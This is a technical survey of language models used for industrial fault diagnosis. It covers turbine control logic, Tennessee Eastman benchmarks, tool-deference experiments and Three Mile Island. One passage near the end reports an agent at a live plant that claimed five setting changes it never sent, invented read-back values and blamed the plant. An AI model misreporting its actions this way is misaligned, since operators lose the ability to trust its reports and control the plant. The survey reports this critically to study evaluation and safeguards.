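Qwen identified the blocks but often got the connections between them wrong. Almost half the connections it listed had no match in the export, even though the comparison ignored which pin they were attached to. The path from `RUNG_29` to `L86CBPS_F_A` contains five connections. If errors are independent, five extracted connections would all be correct only about 3% of the time ($0.51^5$), which is too seldom for an engineer to rely on such a path.

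Some of the trouble came from the document. About 65% of its pages were not diagrams, but the model listed items from them anyway. Printed labels did not always match the internal signal names, and connections that continued on another page were lost. The model also dropped NOT signs. Without its `~`, the bleed-valve equation becomes `(A+D)*B*C`, which requires B to be true when the real logic requires it to be false. An engineer relying on that equation would look for the trip in the wrong turbine state.

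These figures leave out connections the model missed, because the researchers could not match the export to individual pages. A missed connection removes a possible cause from a backward trace without any sign of the omission.

Results from single pages had seemed plausible, and on the 100-page sample Qwen got three-quarters of the equations right, twice its rate for the whole document. The full run took 3.1 hours on four H200 graphics processors and cost about $124, which is little for a power plant. The approach was abandoned because of its errors, since every later stage would have treated the extracted wiring as correct.

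The team only then asked controls engineers where the PDF came from, and learned that the software that produced it could export the same logic as a table. Fu and Gabriel conclude that a project should look for the original source before it chooses a model. They apply this to piping and instrumentation diagrams too, which Argonne now uses a vision model to read for PRO-AID. A vision model still makes sense for a plant that has only the drawing.

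CSA gives Neo similar advice from experience. Printed logic looks almost nothing like what the engineering software shows, and the Control Specification, a document supplied with each turbine, can contain glaring errors. Some specifications describe a diesel starting motor for a turbine that has an electric one. Others list settings that differ from those in the running controller, and people cause trouble by changing the controller to match the document.

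### An agent that planned its own searches

A second prototype used the correct graph but let the language model plan the search. The model could look up blocks and signals, trace paths, write its own database queries and decide when it had enough evidence. Fu and Gabriel compared this agent with the fixed searches on 40 questions, each asked three times. Both used the same graph, the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model and the same instructions for writing the answer.

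| Measure | Agent | Fixed searches |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark for correctness | 85% | 94% |
| Median response time | 14.2 s | 4.8 s |
| Response time exceeded by 5% of queries | 108.6 s | 12.7 s |
| Average tokens per question | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Average database calls | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Overlap between repeated searches | 0.61 | 1.0 |

The last row is the Jaccard index, the number of items that two searches have in common divided by the number that appear in either:

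$$J(X,Y)=\frac{|X\cap Y|}{|X\cup Y|}$$

If two searches each return 20 items and share 15 of them, the index is 15/25, or 0.60. An engineer who asked the agent the same question twice could therefore see about a quarter of the evidence change, even though the control logic had not changed. The agent made between 0 and 31 database calls per question. When it made none, its answer used no evidence from the plant, much as DeepSeek-R1 gave Grid-Mind a capacity without running the solver. The fixed version always searches before the model writes its answer.

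An overlap of 1.0 shows that the fixed searches are repeatable, which their design almost guarantees. It does not show that they are complete, because a fixed search that leaves out a relevant signal will leave it out every time.

The marks for correctness are weaker evidence than the times and call counts. Software generated the questions from eight templates, a language model wrote the reference answers, and a language model awarded the marks. The 94% is an average mark, not the share of answers that were right. Each reference answer covered only the part of the graph that its question type called for, which is what a fixed search retrieves. Irrelevant details were penalised, so the agent may have lost marks for true statements about neighbouring signals.

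All the questions were about the part of one controller's graph around a single alarm, about 12% of its nodes, and the logic came from a single vendor's format. Fu and Gabriel use the marks to compare versions during development, not to estimate accuracy at the plants. For eight known kinds of question, their choice seems right even if the nine-point difference is an accident of the test, because the agent's planning made the system slower and less predictable without adding anything operators needed. Fu and Gabriel would still use an agent where nobody can list the necessary steps in advance.

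### The bleed-valve trip of October 2025

In October 2025, a bleed-valve fault tripped a turbine at a unit where the assistant is installed, and the researchers later replayed the incident. When asked what produces `L86CBPS_F_A`, the assistant retrieved `RUNG_29`, its equation and the input for valve position. It would have retrieved the same information on a day without a trip, because the control logic describes only what can happen.

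A separate trip-analysis tool provided the evidence of what actually happened by examining the historian's records. The command to the valve had fallen from 100 to 40, while the position feedback stayed near 97. That gap accounts for input A. The paper does not report the recorded values of B and C, but the equation implies that B was false and C was true when the signal came on.

Fu and Gabriel write that the records confirm the valve did not move. The records show only that the feedback did not change, which could also happen if the position sensor had failed. If the valve did stick, the logic and the two recorded values don't show why. GE sells a stainless-steel replacement meant to reduce corrosion in the valve body, with a cleaner air supply and its own solenoid. GE's *Stainless steel compressor bleed valves* describes this replacement as part of the answer to a frequent cause of trips.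 Corrosion, dirty air and a faulty solenoid are therefore all plausible causes, and Fu and Gabriel report no inspection that would decide between them.

The comparison also requires a position sensor on the valve. Combined Cycle Journal's *TURBINE TIP 12* describes bleed valves that lack position indicators and can stay open unnoticed, reducing the turbine's output. The logic for those valves would have no input A to trace.

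This replay is the only field incident in the paper, and the researchers knew which signal to ask about. Site policies do not allow usage records to leave the plants, so there are no figures on whether engineers now find the cause of a trip sooner.

### A speed signal described as a temperature

The assistant's printed answer for `L86CBPS_F_A` gives the right blocks, equation and input values, and recognises D as a latch. It describes the input `L14HT` as a "high-temperature condition" and the input `L14HS` as a "high-speed condition". It also describes a group of signals further upstream as "tank level and pressure indicators". Most of these signals have names such as `TNK14HS2_SEL` and `TNK14HR1`.

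GE's naming code suggests a different meaning. CSA explains that L marks a logic signal and that the number comes from a standard list of device types, where 14 means a speed level. The H stands for the high-pressure shaft, not "high". For example, `L14HR` is true when that shaft is at rest. *Getting a better understanding of gas turbine control* later describes `L14HS` as the operating-speed signal, which usually comes on at about 95% of full speed.

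The thread does not mention `L14HT`, and CSA warns that GE sometimes breaks its own rules. But the first part of the name indicates another speed level of the same shaft, which also fits the equation. If `L14HT` marks some lower speed, then C true and B false means that the shaft is turning but is below operating speed. The turbine is then starting up or slowing down, which is when the bleed valves are needed. A high temperature has no obvious role in this logic.

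The language model probably invented the tanks as well. In the thread, `TNH` is the speed of the high-pressure shaft, and names containing K belong to fixed settings such as `K60RB`, a speed limit used during shutdown. So `TNK14HS2` is most likely a setting for the operating-speed signal. The model seems to have expanded "TNK" to "tank", as it did H to "high" and T to "temperature".

The search retrieved the correct evidence, and the errors arose when the model gave signal names meanings that nothing in the printed evidence supports. It was instructed to answer only from that evidence, but putting a signal name into plain words requires knowing what the name means. An operator who believed the answer might look for overheating, find none and doubt that the trip was genuine, or send someone to inspect a tank. An engineer who knows GE's code could see the mistake in the graph on the same screen,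 but someone as new to the code as Neo could not.

Fu and Gabriel print the answer without correcting it. Their benchmark might not have exposed the mistake, because its marking scheme covered missing signals, wrong directions and contradictions of the graph, but not mistakes about what a name means. Rules like Klymenko's, which check numbers and the named cause, would also miss it.

A glossary would help, as it did with the building abbreviations that Trane's model misread. ToolboxST already holds descriptions of many signals, and software could send them to the model along with the signal names. CSA warned Neo that some signals have no description and others have a wrong one. One fault signal on Neo's turbine was described as a fault in the servo that positions the compressor's inlet vanes, but CSA pointed out that the signal can also come on when someone has miscalibrated the position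 sensor after maintenance. If the model repeated the description in that case, a technician would go and check a working servo.

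## Tennessee Eastman tests of whether the language model improves on the diagnostic tool

In Klymenko's system, the language model had to repeat the detectors' verdict, so it passed every wrong verdict on to the operator. A model allowed to reject its diagnostic tool's verdicts might catch some of those mistakes, but it might also reject correct verdicts. Researchers have measured both effects on a simulated chemical plant, where they know the cause of every fault because they chose it.

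### A chemical plant that exists only in software

The Tennessee Eastman process, which Downs and Vogel published in 1993, is a simulation modelled on a real process at the Eastman company. Gases react in a cooled reactor to form liquid products. A condenser, a separator and a stripper recover the products, and a compressor sends unreacted gas back to the reactor. The simulator provides 41 measurements, such as flows and pressures, and 12 control settings, mostly valve positions. It can introduce 21 faults, 15 of which have published causes, including a lost feed, a sticking valve and a slow change in the speed of the reactions.

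Diagnosis is hard because the controllers respond to every fault. If the reactor's cooling water arrives too warm, a controller opens the cooling valve further and the reactor returns to its normal temperature. The lasting sign of the fault is then an unusual valve position, even though the valve is working properly. The recycled gas also spreads disturbances between units.

The simulated plant became a common test because researchers can repeat a fault and check each diagnosis against the known cause. At a real plant the cause may stay in doubt, as it did for the feedwater heaters Nguyen and colleagues studied. The simulation is less suited to testing what operators should do next. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) points out that conventional benchmarks of this kind may lack standby equipment, explicit permissions for each action and independent safety interlocks.

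### How FaultExplainer detects a fault

*FaultExplainer* (Khan, Nahar and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) was an early attempt from Purdue University to add a language model. It combined OpenAI models with principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in which readings normally vary together.

The software first scales each variable so that its average in healthy operation is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. It then computes the main directions of variation and keeps enough of them to cover 90% of the total variance. For a new set of readings, $t_i$ is the distance from normal along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the usual variance in that direction. The alarm depends on

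$$T^2=\sum_i \frac{t_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

so a shift counts for more in a direction where the plant seldom moves.

The 90% rule can hide a fault. Suppose a pump's flow and motor current have a correlation of 0.9. They usually rise and fall together, and this shared movement accounts for 95% of the variance, so the software drops the direction in which they move apart. If the flow meter drifts three standard deviations low while the current stays steady, $T^2$ comes to about 2.4, below an alarm threshold of about 6.6. The dropped direction would have added 45 to $T^2$. Engineers often use a second statistic to monitor the dropped directions, but the paper describes only $T^2$.

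FaultExplainer raises an alarm when six readings in a row exceed a threshold that healthy readings exceed 1% of the time. Khan and colleagues put the chance of a false alarm at $0.01^6$, or one in a trillion, if the readings are independent. Successive readings from one plant are seldom independent, so the true chance is probably much higher.

The method missed four of the 15 faults, so the language model was never asked to explain them. One was a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water. Li writes in *FaultExplainer*, a set of slides about the same system, that this change can cause a runaway reaction.

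### Six variables and a list of causes

After an alarm, the software calculates how much each variable contributed to $T^2$. For variable $j$, with scaled reading $x_j$ and weight $p_{ji}$ in direction $i$, the contribution is

$$c_j=x_j\sum_i \frac{t_i\,p_{ji}}{\lambda_i}$$

and the contributions of all the variables add up to $T^2$. The prompt contains the six variables with the largest contributions, their percentage changes from normal and a description of the plant. One version also lists the 15 known causes. The model must give the three most likely causes and explain how each accounts for the changes.

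| Result on the 11 detected faults | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Correct cause among the three, with the list | 7 | 9 |
| Correct cause named first, with the list (calculated) | 4 | 5 |
| Related cause among the three, without the list | 8 | 8 |
| Always answering faults 8, 4 and 5 (calculated) | 7 | 7 |

The last row shows how lenient the marking was. The software takes the six values from a single moment, so they cannot show whether a temperature jumped once or varies at random. Khan and colleagues therefore accepted certain faults in place of one another. Under those rules, a program that ignored the plant's data and always gave the same three fault numbers would have matched GPT-4o. GPT-4o listed the loss of feed A in all 11 answers, though it was the true cause only once.

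When the models answered without the list, the researchers judged whether each answer was related to the true cause. This favours broad answers. GPT-4o proposed a change in feed composition for six faults, but only one of them was a feed-composition fault, and it did not propose this for the other two feed-composition faults. The eight related answers from each model are therefore weak evidence that it can diagnose faults nobody has described to it.

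### Explanations that fit all six changes and are wrong

The models did well when the readings clearly indicated one cause. In fault 7, the supply pressure of a feed containing A and C fell. The controller had opened the feed valve 13% further, yet the flow was down 9%. Both models correctly explained that the valve was compensating for a weak supply.

Fault 10 was a random variation in the temperature of feed C, but none of the six variables was directly linked to it. The largest changes were a rise of about 44% in the flow of feed A and a similar change in its valve setting. GPT-4o proposed a loss of feed A and explained the higher flow by suggesting that the controllers were compensating for a "perceived loss". It then connected the extra feed to changes in the stripper's steam and temperature, a link that Khan and colleagues call an apparent hallucination. o1-preview instead attributed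 the fault to a slow decline in reaction speed and gave a plausible chemical explanation for every change.

Fault 13 was a drift in reaction speed, but without the list both models attributed it to a shortage of component D. GPT-4o wrote that the shortage could raise the reactor pressure but did not explain how. o1-preview gave a fuller mechanism and again accounted for all six changes.

o1-preview also accounted for all six changes in the two printed cases that it got right. An operator therefore could not use the completeness of its explanation to tell a correct diagnosis from a wrong one. Six percentage changes leave room for many stories, and a model with more knowledge of chemistry can tell a better one about the wrong cause.

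### Why contributions are weaker evidence than equations

A contribution measures how far a reading has moved from its usual pattern. It does not show whether the variable caused the disturbance, was affected by a disturbance that began elsewhere, or moved because a controller was correcting something. FaultExplainer also takes the values from the end of a recording, many hours after the fault began, so they do not show the order in which the variables changed.

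The equations in Argonne's PRO-AID are more informative than variables' contributions. An equation that still balances can rule out faults, whereas a variable's small contribution cannot, because the controllers may have hidden the fault's effect on that variable.

Other statistical methods share the problem to some extent. Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues (2026) applied two methods that score how much each variable influenced a classifier's diagnosis in *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes*. Both helped to find the part of the plant with the fault and usually picked the same variables, but in some cases one came closer to the true cause than the other. PCA has a practical advantage over physical equations because it needs only recordings of healthy operation, so engineers can apply it to equipment that nobody has modelled.

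### A language model that only reports the classifier's result

FaultExplainer used PCA, which detects a fault but does not name it, so the language model had no diagnosis from a tool to improve or make worse. In *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, Liang and Sin (2026) gave the language model a neural network trained to name Tennessee Eastman faults. They instructed the language model to report the network's most probable fault if its probability was at least 0.95, and otherwise to call an ensemble, a group of networks whose combined results also show alternative diagnoses.

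The best language models reached an accuracy of about 0.83 on 100 samples, half of them hard for the network. Following the calling rule every time did not raise their accuracy further, and Liang and Sin conclude that the diagnostic tools limited it. Several open-weight models scored lower with the same tools. The paper does not report how the tools alone scored on these samples under the same marking, so it cannot show how much accuracy, if any, the best models lost.

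The marking gave half a point when the true fault appeared only as an alternative. In the printed example, Gemini 2.5 Flash reported fault 15 as the most likely, with a probability of about 30%, followed by fault 21 with 29% and fault 9 with 12%. The true fault was one of the two alternatives. Listing them was useful, because a report that named only fault 15 would have been wrong without expressing any doubt. The report also advised the operator to check for symptoms of faults 15 and 21, but did not name any. A language model acting as judge still gave it full marks for quality.

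### Kim's test with and without the tool's verdict

Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested directly whether a language model improves on its diagnostic tool. The main experiment, published in October, used 150 Tennessee Eastman runs that Kim had held back for the final test, with 25 runs of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. The faults were a changed ratio of feeds A and C, warm or cold cooling water at the reactor, loss of feed A, slow drift in reaction speed, and a sticking cooling valve at the condenser.

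The tool was a logistic regression, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs for each condition and picks the most probable condition. It was trained on 50 other runs of each condition. Seven language models took the same test: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, Qwen 3.8, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. They received definitions of the six conditions and a summary of 52 variables that gave each variable's average deviation from normal, largest deviation and trend.

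Each model diagnosed every run three times. In the first call, it was given only the summary. The second call repeated the same prompt, because a model's answer can change between calls even at a temperature of zero. The third added one line with the tool's verdict, which the prompt labelled a "prior" and "not itself physical evidence". The prompt didn't include a probability for the verdict or how often the tool had been right.

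| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.67% |
| Language models with the tool's verdict | 77.43% |
| Tool alone | 83.33% |
| Choosing the right source every time | 92.76% |

Adding the tool's verdict raised the models' accuracy by 12.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.7 to 15.9), but the combination was 5.9 points less accurate than the tool alone (interval 0.7 to 12.0). A study that compared only the first two rows would have found the improvement and missed the shortfall. In a plant that already had this tool, putting one of these models between the tool and the operator would, on average, have reduced accuracy.

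### Missed corrections and harmful acceptances

Kim sorted the errors by which source had been right. In a missed correction, the tool is right, the model is wrong without it, and the model still answers wrongly after being given the tool's diagnosis. For example, Qwen 3.8 diagnosed a loss of feed A when the fault was a change in the feed ratio. It gave the same answer on the repeat call and after being given the tool's correct diagnosis.

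A harmful acceptance is the reverse case, in which the model is right on its own but abandons its answer for the tool's wrong one. In one normal run, Claude Sonnet 5 twice answered that the plant was normal. The tool then reported a sticking condenser valve, and Sonnet changed its answer to match.

With seven models and 150 runs there were 1,050 cases. The published counts give the following breakdown:

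| Who was right before the combination | Cases | Combined answer right | Combined answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 571 | 9 |
| Tool only | 295 | 155 | 140 missed corrections |
| Language model only | 99 | 84 | 15 harmful acceptances |
| Neither | 76 | 3 | 73 |

Compared with the tool alone, the combination corrected 87 wrong verdicts but turned 149 right ones wrong. In most of those 149 cases, the models kept their own wrong answers. Yang and colleagues had found the opposite problem, agents repeating a tool's false results, which also happened here but less often. Fourteen of the 15 harmful acceptances matched the tool's wrong answer exactly, and the repeat calls never produced that answer by chance.

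The averages combine models that behaved very differently. The accuracy of each model alone follows from Kim's counts:

| Model | Alone | With the tool | Tool's corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
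| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |

Sonnet was the only model that did better with the tool than the tool did alone. The margin was one run out of 150, and Sonnet mostly copied the tool's diagnosis. Without the tool, Sonnet was the least accurate model. Opus apparently did not use the tool's diagnoses at all. No model both accepted at least 80% of the tool's corrections and kept at least 80% of its own correct answers.

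### Normal operation and a sticking valve

Of the tool's 25 mistakes, 14 were false alarms on normal runs, 10 were on a single fault and 1 was on another. Kim does not name the fault that accounted for 10 of them, but it was probably the sticking condenser valve. FaultExplainer's PCA could not detect this fault either, and every false alarm that the language models copied was for this fault.

If so, the tool was right on 26 of the 50 runs that were either normal or had a sticking valve, which is close to chance. It was right on 99 of the 100 runs with the other four conditions. The models had no access to this record. A fixed program could have used it to accept verdicts on those four faults and flag the other two verdicts as doubtful, but Kim did not test such a rule.

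This also makes the 92.76% ceiling look optimistic. A model that diagnosed the four clear faults perfectly and always answered "normal" on the remaining 50 runs would get 125 of 150 right, the same score as the tool. Opus's published counts match that pattern exactly. When only one source was right on the 50 unclear runs, it would then be largely by luck, and picking the right one every time would require evidence that neither had. Of the 99 cases that only the language model got right, 94 were normal runs on which the tool raised a false alarm.

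The main result also depends on the share of normal runs, which made up one-sixth of the test. The tool reported a fault in 56% of normal runs and the combination in 9.7%. On runs with a real fault, the tool was right 91% of the time and the combination 75%. At those rates, the combination would have outscored the tool if normal runs had made up more than about 26% of the test. If half the runs had been normal, the combination would have scored about 83% and the tool about 68%.

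The language model would be given few normal runs in a plant that calls it only after a reliable alarm, but many in a plant whose detector often raises false alarms. A language model that tends to classify runs as normal could be useful in the second plant, though it would still miss more real faults than the diagnostic tool. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor basis for choosing between them where a missed fault does far more harm than a false alarm.

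### Instructions, a different tool and more reasoning

Kim then tried to remove the deficit. One prompt described the model's own reading and the tool's diagnosis as two fallible sources and told the model to choose the one with better support from the evidence. A second version also included the model's earlier diagnosis. Kim also replaced the logistic regression with a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of 400 decision trees.

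| Version | Combined accuracy | Compared with the better source alone | Missed corrections | Harmful acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.4% | −5.9 points | 140 of 295 | 15 of 99 |
| Instruction to weigh both sources | 76.1% | −7.2 points | 161 of 295 | 6 of 99 |
| Same instruction plus the earlier diagnosis | 72.2% | −11.1 points | 215 of 295 | 0 of 99 |
| Random forest as the tool | 78.2% | −5.7 points | 116 of 272 | 10 of 72 |

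The instruction to weigh both sources made the models more sceptical of the tool but no better at judging when it was wrong. Adding their earlier diagnosis made them more sceptical still. It eliminated harmful acceptances, but the models missed almost three-quarters of the corrections. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 65.3%. The earlier diagnosis always came just before the request to decide, so its position may have caused some of this effect.

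Kim compared low and high reasoning effort on the four models for which development tests had shown a difference. Higher effort raised accuracy by 5.2 points when the models worked alone and by 2.2 points when they had the tool, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. With the tool, the models still scored 4.2 points below the better source, but the interval included zero, so it is unclear from this smaller test whether the deficit remained. Opus typically used no reasoning tokens even at the high setting, so its unchanged score is weak evidence about the value of reasoning.

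### Physical evidence against wrong advice

A model might resist bad advice better if its evidence pointed more directly to the fault. Kim tested this on vibration recordings of rolling bearings from Case Western Reserve University. A damaged spot on a bearing's outer ring produces an impact each time a ball passes over it. For $n$ balls of diameter $d$, on a circle of diameter $D$ and with contact angle $\varphi$, the impacts come at a frequency of

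$$f_{outer}=\frac n2\,f_{shaft}\left(1-\frac dD\cos\varphi\right)$$

where $f_{shaft}$ is the number of shaft turns per second. In one recording the predicted frequency was 107.3 Hz, and the processed vibration signal had a peak at 108.4 Hz, more than 23 times as strong as the background. The model received either a general summary of the vibration or a summary that included such matches and explained which damage each frequency indicates. The prompt then claimed that an engineer suspected a different fault.

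Kim measured how often this advice overturned a right answer and subtracted how often a plain repeat did:

$$H=P(\text{wrong after advice}\mid\text{right alone})-P(\text{wrong on repeat}\mid\text{right alone})$$

On cases that a model diagnosed correctly from both summaries, $H$ averaged 34.1% with the general summary and 9.5% with the summary of fault-specific evidence. Six of the seven models improved, and GLM-5.3 did not change. That summary contained more information and was also better arranged, so the test does not separate the effect of the added information from that of the arrangement.

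Merely rearranging the measurements did not help on Tennessee Eastman. In a separate test on development data, Kim grouped the same measurements by part of the plant and again gave the models wrong advice. $H$ was 10.7% before the regrouping and 12.4% after, a difference that could be chance. The regrouping added no new physical quantity, such as a heat balance, that could be evidence for or against a fault. A residual like PRO-AID's would add one, but Kim did not test residuals.

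Fault-specific evidence can also bias a model towards reporting damage. With this evidence, models tested on XJTU-SY, another bearing dataset, called 87.5% of healthy bearings damaged, up from 26.1%. They called 0.6% of damaged bearings healthy, down from 48.3%, and overall accuracy barely changed.

### Stronger tools, newer models and a contrary result

Kim chose the diagnostic tool partly for its mistakes. Both candidates had to make at least 15 errors on the development runs, and Kim picked the logistic regression because it left more cases that only a language model got right. This was sensible for studying how models choose between sources, but we can learn little from it about plants with better tools. Pal, Ray and colleagues, in *A Compact CNN-Transformer Model for Robust Fault Diagnosis in Large-Scale Chemical Processes*, describe the performance of learned classifiers on this benchmark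 as close to saturation. *LaplaceDiag* (November 2026) reports that a tool without a language model identified the right valve in 248 of 249 evaluations for one fault and in all 249 for another. A language model that changes the verdicts of such an accurate tool has almost no errors to correct and could introduce many.

The main result was weaker in the bearing data. In 22 comparisons with enough tool errors to be informative, the combination was clearly worse than the better source in three and clearly better in one. The other 18 were inconclusive. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) reports a similar failure in a model that diagnosed faults in cloud software. With its most accurate set of tools, the model chose the wrong cause in 16.4% of cases. Depending on the toolset, it had considered the true cause in 84% to 95% of the cases it got wrong.

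More capable models have appeared since the seven Kim tested, and they may do better. The original setup may also have limited the models' performance, because the prompt played down the tool's diagnosis and allowed no written reasoning in the answer, and the models ran at low reasoning effort.

*Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports a result more favourable to language models on a revised version of the Tennessee Eastman plant. Claude Sonnet 5 could update its diagnosis as each episode developed, and its final answer was right in 26 of 39 episodes, compared with three for a table of nine alarm rules. Its first answer was right in only ten episodes, so an operator who acted on it would usually have been misled. Sonnet named a correct cause at some point in 33 episodes but kept to it in only 22.

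The rule table is a much weaker baseline than Kim's classifier, which was trained on 50 runs of each condition from the same simulator used for the test. Few plants have 50 recordings of the same fault. Alhazmi also trained a random forest on 48 scenarios covering a wide range of disturbances, and it named the right fault in only 52.1% of cases on 16 new scenarios. The language models were not run on those scenarios, so we don't know whether they would have beaten a classifier trained on so few examples.

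## Answers that are faithful to wrong readings

In the Tennessee Eastman tests, the simulated sensors were accurate apart from ordinary noise, so a wrong diagnosis came from the tool or the language model. At a real plant, the readings can mislead too, as the drifting flow meter did in the pump example. The best-documented case happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, long before language models.

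### A valve light at Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling water rose, and a relief valve opened to let some of it out. The reactor shut down automatically after eight seconds. Five seconds later the pressure had dropped far enough for the valve to close, but it stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

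A control-room light showed that the power that opened the valve had gone off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. *Safety Injection Occurs at TMI-2*, a record by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an earlier failure of the same valve in March 1978. Operators missed that failure because the control room had no indication of the valve's position. The plant then added an indicator, but the light the crew relied on a year later showed only the signal to the valve.

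The second misleading indication, the water level in the pressurizer, was accurate. The pressurizer is a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling water under pressure. The crew also used its level to judge how much water the whole system held. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the reactor vessel had no level gauge because it was always full in normal operation.

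Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The pressurizer level kept rising. Operators had learned never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because that makes pressure hard to control, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. A few minutes later the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level rose while the system was losing water. By 6:48 a.m. as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered, and part of it melted. The President's Commission concluded that leaving the emergency pumps at full flow would have prevented the damage, even with the valve stuck open.

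### A thought experiment with two indications

Suppose the crew had had a language model, and software had given it only two facts: "relief valve closed" and "pressurizer level high and rising". It would probably have written that the valve had closed, the system had plenty of water and the emergency pumps were adding too much. A check against the supplied evidence would have found nothing wrong with the first statement, and the other two followed from what the operators had been taught. One operator later testified that he had thought the same.

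Adding the plant's written procedures might not have helped. The commission found that the procedure for a stuck relief valve did not explain that the reactor would keep losing coolant until someone closed a second valve behind it.

Other readings did contradict the two indications:

| Reading | Why it was a warning | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Drain pipe behind the valve, up to 285°F | One procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve | The pipe often ran near 200°F because of a small leak, and the valve had just been open |
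| High water in the reactor building's sump, 4:11 a.m. | Water was escaping from somewhere | An operator had the sump pumps stopped because he did not know the source |
| Neutron count above normal, 4:20 a.m. | Steam was displacing water in the core | Nobody recognised the cause |
| Coolant pumps shaking, soon after 5 a.m. | They were pumping steam as well as water | The crew turned them off to protect them |

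Even without these, software could have compared the coolant's pressure and temperature. Water boils at a temperature $T_{boil}$ that depends on its pressure $P$, so the margin to boiling is

$$M=T_{boil}(P)-T$$

The readings here come from the chronology in the NRC's *Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), and the boiling points come from standard steam tables. Fifteen seconds into the accident, the hottest coolant was at 611°F and 2,147 psi, about 35°F below boiling. At six minutes it was at 584°F and 1,350 psi, which is its boiling point at that pressure. It was still at the boiling point between 20 minutes and an hour.

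A zero margin would have shown that steam could be forming outside the pressurizer, and therefore that the water level there no longer indicated how much water the system held. It would not have identified the stuck valve. The bulletin told operators of similar reactors not to rely on the level alone. It also set conditions for turning off the emergency pumps, including a margin of at least 50°F.

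### Six ways for evidence to be wrong

| What goes wrong | Example | Can a consistency check reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Biased or stuck sensor | A flow meter reads 5% high | Yes, if another reading or equation depends on the same quantity. A frozen value may be noticeable on its own |
| Command shown as an actual state | A "valve closed" light that reports only the signal | Only with separate evidence, such as a position switch or the temperature downstream |
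| Stale or misaligned data | The present level beside a flow from ten minutes ago | Usually, if the readings have reliable timestamps. In steady running, old and new values agree |
| Corruption between instrument and screen | Software converts a value wrongly | Missing, impossible or repeated values are easy to find. A plausible wrong value needs a second source |
| Physical model outside its calibrated range | A heat-transfer equation fitted at full load and used during start-up | Comparing the inputs with the calibrated range reveals it. A residual alone may look like a fault |
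| Fault that nobody modelled | A leak from a pipe missing from the drawings | Sometimes, as a mismatch that fits no known fault. It can also imitate a known one |

In reading the pressurizer level, the crew used a model outside its range. The gauge worked, but their rule, that a high level meant plenty of water, applied only while the rest of the system was full of liquid. The crew also had stale data, because the alarm printer ran more than an hour behind events and jammed at one point.

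Language models can also confuse a command with its result. *Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes agents that adjusted settings at a live plant through a safety layer. In one run, an agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five setting changes, four of them with values it claimed to have read back. It twice saw that the setting had not moved and blamed the plant. Comparing its reports with the safety layer's log would have exposed the error at the first invented change.

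Readings also get corrupted after they leave the sensor. Klymenko reports fixing faults in Eclipse Milo, software that carries readings between industrial devices. It had mishandled some large whole numbers when converting or subtracting them, which changes a reading even though the instrument works correctly.

The remedy for models used outside their range is fairly simple. *AgentAM* (2026), which connects a language model to a prediction model for metal 3D printing, clamps requests to the prediction model's training range. It also recommends that a tool return this range with its results, so the language model does not have to guess it. Otherwise, an operator could receive a prediction for the edge of the range and believe it described the condition they had asked about.

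### A mass balance that does not add up

Like the heat balance at Argonne, a mass balance can show that something is wrong without showing what. Take a tank with a floor area $A$ of 20 square metres, a meter on the inlet, another on the outlet and a level gauge. For inflow $F_{in}$, outflow $F_{out}$ and level $h$, the residual of the mass balance is

$$r=F_{in}-F_{out}-A\,\frac{dh}{dt}$$

The inlet meter reads 400 cubic metres an hour, the outlet meter reads 380, and the level has been steady for half an hour. The residual is 20 cubic metres an hour. If all three instruments and the equation were right, the level would have risen by half a metre. At least four explanations fit the readings equally well:

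| Possible cause | True inflow and outflow | True level | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inlet meter reads 20 too high | 380 and 380 | Steady | A second inlet meter |
| Outlet meter reads 20 too low | 400 and 400 | Steady | A flow reading further downstream |
| Level gauge is stuck | 400 and 380 | Rising 1 metre an hour | A second gauge or a look at the tank |
| Leak of 20 | 400 and 380 | Steady | Water on the floor or in a drain |

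An explanation that named the leak as the cause would be a guess. A zero residual does not prove that nothing is wrong either. If the inlet meter reads 20 too high and the outlet meter later drifts up by the same amount, the mismatch disappears even though both readings are wrong.

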